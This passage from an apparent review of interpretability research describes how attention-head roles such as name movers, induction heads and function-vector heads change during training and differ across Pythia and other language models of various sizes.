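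The roles sometimes moved between heads during training. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. L5H9, the main successor head, lost that role towards the end of training, just as L11H0 was becoming a stronger successor head. The model's performance on the tasks remained steady.

To find out whether the model still performed IOI in the same way, Tigges and colleagues measured three steps by path patching:

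- how much of the heads' direct effect on the answer came from name movers and copy-suppression heads;
- how much of the influence on the name movers came from S-inhibition heads;
- how much of the influence on the S-inhibition heads came from induction and duplicate-token heads.

These shares were generally above 50%, and the share for the last stage before the output was above 70%. The shares stayed fairly level after the circuit formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The procedure therefore seems more stable than the assignment of heads to its steps.

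The criteria for these labels were loose, which weakens this conclusion. A head could count as a name mover if ablating it lowered performance and it copied more than 10% of names in the OV test. In GPT-2 Small, the average head scored up to 20% on a similar test. The measurements could therefore miss a change in how the model performs a step if the new heads still met these criteria.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) also found heads that changed function, in a much smaller model with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. The paper's measure, the refined local learning coefficient, estimates a head's complexity from how much the model's loss rises when the head's weights change slightly. A head that works only within a narrow range of weights scores higher because specifying it takes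 more information.

The researchers recorded this score throughout training. Heads that ended training with the same role had similarly shaped curves, and a clustering algorithm given only the curves grouped the heads by role. After 8,500 steps, several heads helped predict common short sequences of tokens. Some of them had become previous-token or induction heads by the end of training.

The measure also revealed a difference between L1H6 and L1H7, which are both labelled induction heads. They ended with nearly equal scores on general text, but L1H6 scored much higher on code. Ablating L1H6 did the most damage on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. The label is correct for both heads, but it omits L1H6's specialisation.

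### From induction heads to function-vector heads

One change in the role of attention heads seems to recur across Pythia models. It involves in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. For example, given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the model should answer "slow". Function-vector (FV) heads produce and carry the function vector, which represents such a task and can make the model perform it without useful examples.

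Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identified FV heads by activation patching. They first averaged a head's output over many prompts with correct examples of a task *t*, which gives a vector $\bar{a}_t$. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might lead to "small", and replaced the head's output with the average. The head's FV score is the resulting change in the model's probability for the right answer *y*:

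$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}_t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

In this formula, $\tilde{p}$ is the prompt with shuffled answers, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of *y*. If the patch raises the probability of "slow" from 0.05 to 0.20, the score is 0.15. Yin and Steinhardt averaged this score over 37 tasks and compared it with an induction score measured on repeated random tokens. They tested 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

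In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both function vector (FV) score and induction score. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. The scores were still related, because the top FV heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that introduced the idea, suggests why the scores are related but mostly pick out different heads. In GPT-J, the heads with the largest effects attended most to the answers in the examples, roughly as an induction head would, but several of them did not show the induction pattern on random tokens.

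Because of this relationship, ablating induction heads can also remove FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt avoided the problem by ablating only induction heads outside the top 2% for FV score, and only FV heads outside the top 2% for induction score. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing these induction heads lowered accuracy on in-context tasks about as much as removing random heads, while removing the FV heads lowered it substantially. The gap grew with model size, and in Pythia-70M the two kinds of heads had similar effects.

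Olsson and colleagues had argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning, but they measured in-context learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, removing induction heads impaired in-context learning more than removing FV heads did in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank with size. The comparison on in-context tasks also favours FV heads somewhat, because researchers select them for their causal effect on such tasks but select induction heads only for where they attend. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by testing the ablations on tasks they had not used to select the FV heads.

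They then traced both scores through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000, while FV scores began to rise around step 16,000 and kept rising until the end of training. Many of the final FV heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their FV scores rose. They found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps these heads learn the more complex FV mechanism, which then replaces it. They also consider that the heads may become polysemantic, in which case a head could still perform induction but have a lower induction score because it also attends elsewhere for other functions. They prefer the first explanation because FV heads with low induction scores still matter to the tasks. This shows that a head can be useful without strong induction behaviour, but not that a particular head has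 stopped performing induction. Ablating the former induction heads on repeated text at the end of training would test this more directly.

### The same role in a larger model

Tigges and colleagues found name movers, copy-suppression heads and S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuits of all the Pythia models they analysed from 160 million parameters upwards. But Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger models did. Larger models also had larger circuits, with more heads in the same role.

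The same role can also affect the answer differently in different models. In GPT-2 Small, the copy-suppression heads lower the score of the right name. In the Pythia models, they help, because both names are already strongly predicted when these heads act, and the heads mainly suppress the name that occurs more often. "Copy suppression" therefore describes the heads accurately in both families, while "negative name mover" fits only those in GPT-2 Small.

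In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) tested whether heads in a larger model have broader roles. They studied how Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M handle words with more than one meaning, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning. In Pythia-14M, the strongest was L2H1, with an average weight of 0.76. (The paper counts layers and heads from one.)

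The informative word had always come just before the ambiguous one, so L2H1 could have been little more than a previous-token head. In phrases such as "friendly sort of lamb", where other words separate the two, L2H1 attended mainly to "of". Only one head in Pythia-14M, L2H0, still attended to the informative word. When the informative word was a verb, as in "swung the bat", or a noun in another part of the sentence, as in "The pond was drained", almost entirely different heads attended to it.

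Several heads in Pythia-410M passed these tests. L0H6 and L0H13, for instance, attended to the informative word when other words separated it from the ambiguous one and when it was a different part of speech. Rivière and Trott suggest that a larger model has room for more abstract roles. Pythia-410M also has 16 times as many heads, so it is more likely that at least a few will pass any given set of tests.

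To measure how well each model distinguished word meanings, the researchers compared its vectors for a word in two sentences with human ratings of how related the two meanings were. Ablating the selected heads reduced this agreement in both models, but about 30 times more in Pythia-14M. In the best layer of Pythia-410M, the reduction was no larger than from ablating control heads. Pythia-410M therefore depended less on its selected heads, even though their attention patterns were more general, perhaps because other heads supplied the same information.

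Rivière and Trott also repeated part of the analysis on nine other seeds of Pythia-14M. The ability to separate meanings developed at similar times in all of them. The head that attended most to the informative word was in the third layer in about half of the runs and in the fourth in the others. In the original run, they found a shift they call "passing the baton", in which ablating L2H0 did more harm early in training and ablating L2H1 did more harm later.

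### Evidence from large models

The studies that compare repeated training runs use models of up to 410 million parameters. Tigges and colleagues traced circuits through training in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and Yin and Steinhardt traced head scores in models of up to 6.9 billion. All of these models are far smaller and less capable than the leading models of 2026.

Most of the evidence on larger models concerns whether a role exists. Successor heads occur in several model families, and MAPS found heads that implement the same relations in models with up to 70 billion parameters. Luger and colleagues described individual heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, but in only one version of the model. None of this work tests whether a second training run would produce heads with the same roles at similar depths, or whether roles move between heads during training. Self-repair on IOI prompts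 differs between the smaller and larger Pythia models, so the way heads share a task may also change at much greater scale.

Trott notes that developers rarely release additional seeds or intermediate checkpoints, with Pythia and OLMo 2 among the exceptions. With only the final weights, researchers can test whether a role exists and which heads perform it. They would need at least one more training run of the same model to learn how much of that arrangement is specific to one run.
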